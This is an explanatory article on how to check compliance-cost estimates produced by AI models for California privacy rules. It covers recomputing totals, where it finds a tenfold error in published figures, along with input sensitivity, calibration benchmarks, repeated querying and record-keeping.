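The first step is to get a list of every input from the model: the hours, the wage, the number of firms, the cost in later years, the period and the discount rate. The list should also show how much of the work existing law already requires, and what one "firm" has to do. In his test on AB 1018, Rinehart found that Grok's estimate covered two automated systems per company, and he had to adjust the figures to cover one. Official estimates have the same problem. Behnke and colleagues note that a firm might need several risk assessments, but they assume that most of the cost comes from the first.

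A model can also make up inputs to fit a total it has already given. If it first answers "$11,340 per firm" and later explains this as 120 hours at $94.50, it may have made up the wage to make the multiplication work. It is safer to ask for the inputs before any total exists and multiply them in a spreadsheet.

Each input then needs its own source. One of the smaller duties in the California package was to put a link to the privacy policy inside a firm's mobile app. Behnke and colleagues calculated its cost like this:

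52,326 firms × 43% × 65% × $45.57 = $666,467

| Input | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered by the privacy law | 52,326 | Calculated from business statistics, with assumptions about revenue and data use |
| Share of those firms with a mobile app | 43% | No source beside the calculation |
| Share of those apps without the link | 65% | No source beside the calculation |
| Developer's wage | $91.14 an hour | State wage statistics |
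| Time to add the link | 0.5 hours | The economists' own judgement |

The last two inputs give the $45.57. A reader who doubts the total should check the two percentages first, because the wage is easy to confirm. A model's estimate should be checked the same way, and any input without support should be labeled, for example as "model's guess".

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the EU cost study, tested how good such guesses are in *OpenEstimate*, using 178 statistics about salaries, company funding and health. They calculated averages for unusual groups, such as US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, so that a model was unlikely to have seen the answers. They compared the models' estimates with estimates from a few random records for the same group.

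On average, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five records. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than five records did for 74 per cent of the health statistics, 51 per cent of the funding statistics and 37 per cent of the salaries. Compared with thirty records, it came closer for only 9 per cent of the salaries. But combining the model's estimate with five records was more accurate than using the records alone about 70 per cent of the time in all three subjects.

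The models in that test are now old, and nobody has repeated it with burden hours. Still, the test suggests that an analyst could learn as much about the hours from phoning five or ten firms as from asking a model, and that doing both may be better. But the firms that agree to talk will not be a random sample, and they may have reasons to exaggerate.

### Redoing the arithmetic: a tenfold error

Recomputing a total takes a few minutes and can uncover very large mistakes. In his March 2025 article, Rinehart put the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion, and of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. He says he used the official costs and a 2 per cent discount rate.

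The official cost of risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. If the first year counts in full and each of the nine later years is discounted, the total is:

first-year cost + later yearly cost × (1/1.02 + 1/1.02² + … + 1/1.02⁹) = first-year cost + 8.16 × later yearly cost

This gives $0.46 billion to $0.71 billion, about a tenth of the published range. Discounting the first year as well would lower the result by only 2 per cent. No positive discount rate can explain the gap, because the undiscounted total is $765 million ($207 million plus nine payments of $62 million).

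The other ten-year totals in the article are too high by almost the same factor.

| Ten-year cost at a 2% discount rate | Recomputed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official average of three scenarios | $0.46–0.71 billion | $4.4–7 billion |
| Risk assessments, all covered firms | $0.79–1.22 billion | $7.6–12 billion |
| Automated decisions, official average | $1.86–2.88 billion | $18–28.3 billion |
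| Automated decisions, all covered firms | $3.18–4.93 billion | $31–49 billion |
| Risk assessments, all covered firms, hours from Claude and Grok | $4.79–7.49 billion | $47.3–74.1 billion |

Every published figure is 9.6 to 9.9 times the recomputed one. Different assumptions are unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so a misplaced decimal point or a unit conversion error is more likely. The article contains no explanation, and its totals were unchanged in July 2026.

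The models supplied hours, and Rinehart presents the conversion into ten-year costs as his own work, so the error was not a model's. A person's spreadsheet needs checking as much as a chatbot's answer does.

Comparing the estimate with the cost of the whole package would also have exposed the problem. Behnke and colleagues put the average cost of all the proposed rules at $1.0 billion a year over ten years, or about $10 billion in total, so one part of the package can't cost $18 billion to $28 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) calls the $1.0 billion the average "ongoing" cost, but the ongoing costs it lists add up to at most $927 million a year, so the average must include the expensive first year.

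Correcting the totals lowers Rinehart's preferred estimates, which assume that every covered firm must comply, to about $1 billion for risk assessments and $3 billion to $5 billion for automated decisions. Those are still large sums, but not the "eye popping" ones he describes. The correction doesn't affect his comparison between models and officials, because the factor of ten applies to both.

That comparison also doesn't cover the same firms on both sides. Rinehart writes that Claude's and Grok's costs for risk assessments are ten times the official ones. The models' totals match a calculation that includes all 52,326 firms, but the official range he uses averages the three scenarios. With all firms on both sides, the ratio is about six.

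The tenfold error seems to recur in his September 2025 article on AB 1018. The highest first-year cost for a developer in that article is $132,000, but the highest ten-year total is $8.3 million. Even at twice the first-year cost every year, ten years would total only $2.64 million. A tenth of the published total is $830,000, or an average of $83,000 a year, which fits the yearly figures much better. If the totals are ten times too high, the article's main estimate of $2 million to $6 million per firm should be roughly $200,000 to $600,000.

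### Varying the inputs

Once the calculation is in a spreadsheet, changing one input at a time shows which ones matter. The table starts from a ten-year cost of $586 million for risk assessments. That figure assumes the official average of $207 million in the first year, 22.5 per cent of that amount in each later year (midway between the official figures of 15 and 30 per cent), and a 2 per cent discount rate.

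| Input | Values tried | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| First-year hours per firm | 90 to 580 | $439 million to $2.8 billion |
| Share of covered firms | 25% to 100% | $251 million to $1.0 billion |
| Hourly wage | $56.40 to $148 | $586 million to $1.5 billion |
| Later yearly cost as a share of the first | 15% to 30% | $459 million to $712 million |
| Discount rate | 7% to 0% | $509 million to $625 million |

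ChatGPT gave the lowest estimate of the hours, and Claude and Grok gave the highest. The hours matter most and have the weakest support, so an analyst should spend any research time on them rather than on arguing about the discount rate.

Rinehart took the $148 wage from a website that collects contractors' rates, because he thinks many small businesses would have to hire consultants. Using it raises the first-year cost per firm from $6,768 to $17,760. His point about small firms is fair, but a specialist may need fewer hours than an employee doing the job for the first time, so raising the wage without reconsidering the hours could overstate the cost.

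Errors in several inputs also combine. Suppose that the hours, the wage and the number of firms could each be anywhere from half to double the stated value. At worst, all three are wrong in the same direction and the total is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out. Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and the combined factor is:

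exp(√[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²])

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the factors for the three inputs. If each is 2, the result is 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. For the $207 million first-year cost, the worst-case range is $26 million to $1.7 billion, and the range for independent errors is $62 million to about $690 million. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, the range for independent errors is as likely to contain the true total as each input's range is to contain the true input.

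Errors in cost inputs are often correlated. For the cybersecurity audits in the same package, Behnke and colleagues assumed 750 hours at $75 an hour for firms with revenue under $100 million, and 1,250 hours at $290 for those above $1 billion. Anyone who assumes the wrong size of firm will get both the hours and the wage wrong in the same direction. If the logarithms of the three errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor rises from 3.3 to about 5.5.

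### Can a model supply its own range?

A reader could skip this work and ask the model for a range that it is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If the model is well calibrated, nine in ten of its ranges will contain the true figure. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as that year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles.

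None of the models gave ranges that contained the true answer 90 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1 per cent, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80 per cent of the time, but when it was above 100,000, most fell below 65 per cent. That is discouraging for costs in the millions, though nobody seems to have tested whether asking for "millions of dollars" instead of dollars would help.

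The prompt makes a modest difference. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's success rate was 68.2 per cent, seven points lower than when they asked for 90 per cent confidence. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 considerably and GPT-5.1 hardly at all. The models also tended to give wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, so a wide range is some indication of a less accurate estimate.

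A reader can use such results to widen a model's range. If the model's 90 per cent ranges contain the true value 75 per cent of the time, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range needs to be about 1.43 times as wide on that scale. A range of $100 million to $400 million, centred on $200 million, becomes about $75 million to $540 million. This correction is rough and may be too small for large sums.

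Asking a model for more certainty does not reliably make its range more likely to contain the answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave several small models Fermi questions whose answers were powers of ten. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for 90 per cent confidence, and 64 per cent of the time when they asked for 99 per cent.

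They corrected this with a method called conformal prediction. It measures how far the known answers to practice questions fall outside a model's ranges, then widens new ranges by the amount that would have covered the required share of those answers. This brought the models close to the requested confidence levels. The guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the practice ones, and there is no collection of compliance estimates with measured outcomes to practise on.

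More recent models are still overconfident. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models on estimating the size of an effect from data. Every model's 95 per cent ranges contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's contained it only 46 per cent of the time. The test had few questions, but the models had data to work from, whereas a model guessing burden hours usually has none.

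Models do better when they only have to judge whether an answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 for the accuracy of its stated confidence and a human tester scored 0.105, where lower is better. The comparison is loose because there was only one human tester, but it suggests that good calibration on factual questions doesn't guarantee good ranges.

### Asking the question again

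A language model chooses its words partly at random, so if nothing in its training or the prompt favours a particular figure, repeated answers should vary. An easy way to test for an invented figure is to ask the same question ten times, each in a new session, because a model that can see its previous answer may repeat it. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking each question twice was a simple version of this test.

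If ten sessions give costs from $4,000 to $30,000 per firm, the model may have no stable basis for any of them, or the question may be ambiguous. The next step is to compare the inputs, because one session may have estimated the cost for a small shop and another for a bank.

Stable answers are much weaker evidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. The test uses one answer generated by always picking the likeliest next word and 15 generated with some randomness. If all 16 mean the same thing and are wrong, comparing them can't reveal the error.

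Invented figures can be stable for several reasons. The model may have learned a false number from its training text. It may have a stock phrase, like the "USD 3.3 billion" in Li and Liu's experiment. Or it may make the same wrong assumption each time, such as counting work that existing law already requires. Statisticians separate the two parts of an error like this:

average squared error = bias² + variance

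Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures only the variance of its answers. If they cluster tightly around 120 hours and firms need 300, the variance is small, but the estimate is biased low by 180 hours.

Changing the question can reveal some of what repeating it misses. An analyst can change details that should not affect the cost, such as the order of the duties or the role assigned to the model, and see whether the figure moves. The analyst can also make changes that should affect it, such as removing half the duties or making the firm ten times larger. If the figure stays at $11,340 after all these changes, it does not depend on the rule.

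A model's stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts that asked for confidence in different ways, such as on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 10, and found that larger models gave more stable ratings. Asking for several estimates in one reply does not replace these tests either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that the technique does not remove bias in every case.

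A second model's agreement can also mislead, since models share many errors. *AgentTime* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predict their own scores on programming tasks. Both overestimated by an average of 20 percentage points, although they come from different companies. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its scores, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated them. A correction that works for one version of a model may therefore make the next version's estimates worse.

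### Comparing with costs that someone measured

The best outside check is a similar rule that firms have already had to follow. An analyst would look for a survey of the hours that firms of similar size spent on similar duties, though such surveys are rare, and then ask why the new rule should cost more or less. Fortune's *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* (2024) contrasts agencies' rough advance estimates with research on real-world data, which points to high compliance costs, especially for midsize companies.

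Where no close match exists, a broad measurement can still show that a figure is absurd. Trebbi and Zhang found that firms spent an average of 1.34 per cent of their wage bill on all regulatory compliance. A firm with 100 employees who each earn $60,000 a year has an annual wage bill of $6 million, so average compliance spending would be about $80,000 a year.

The official estimate of $6,768 for a risk assessment is about 8 per cent of that amount. At 580 hours and the same wage, the assessment would cost $32,712, or about 41 per cent. One new document seems unlikely to take two fifths as much work as all existing regulation combined, which counts somewhat against the highest model estimate. That estimate could still be right, because the first year is unusually expensive and a firm that handles a lot of personal data may be far from average.

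### The record to keep

An estimate that passes these checks can still become useless if the rule changes and nobody knows which version the estimate covered. In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its proposal. According to the National Law Review (2025), the agency expected the changes to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64 per cent of the earlier cost. The agency's later *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of the revised package at $4.8 billion over ten years. Someone who compared that figure with a model's estimate for the 2024 proposal would be comparing two different sets of rules.

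The record should therefore include the inputs, their sources, the range, the model, the prompt, the date and the version of the rule. Rinehart's September article includes much of this, such as the version of the bill (17 July 2025) and links to the full chats. The example below is a record of his March estimate for risk assessments, using the hours from Claude and Grok and the corrected total.

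| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Ten-year cost to businesses of California's risk assessments, discounted at 2% |
| Version of the rule | 2024 proposal for the official inputs; not stated for the models |
| Inputs | 400–580 hours in the first year, 150–240 hours in each later year, $56.40 an hour, 52,326 firms |
| Sources | Wage and number of firms from Behnke and colleagues; no source for the hours |
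| Range | $4.8–7.5 billion, reflecting only the spread in the hours |
| Model | Claude and Grok, versions not stated in the article |
| Prompt | Act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year and each later year; full text in the linked chats |
| Date | March 2025 |

Readers can see from the sources entry that the total depends on an hours figure with no source, however carefully the total was calculated. If a survey of firms later measures those hours, anyone can enter the result in the record and recalculate the total.
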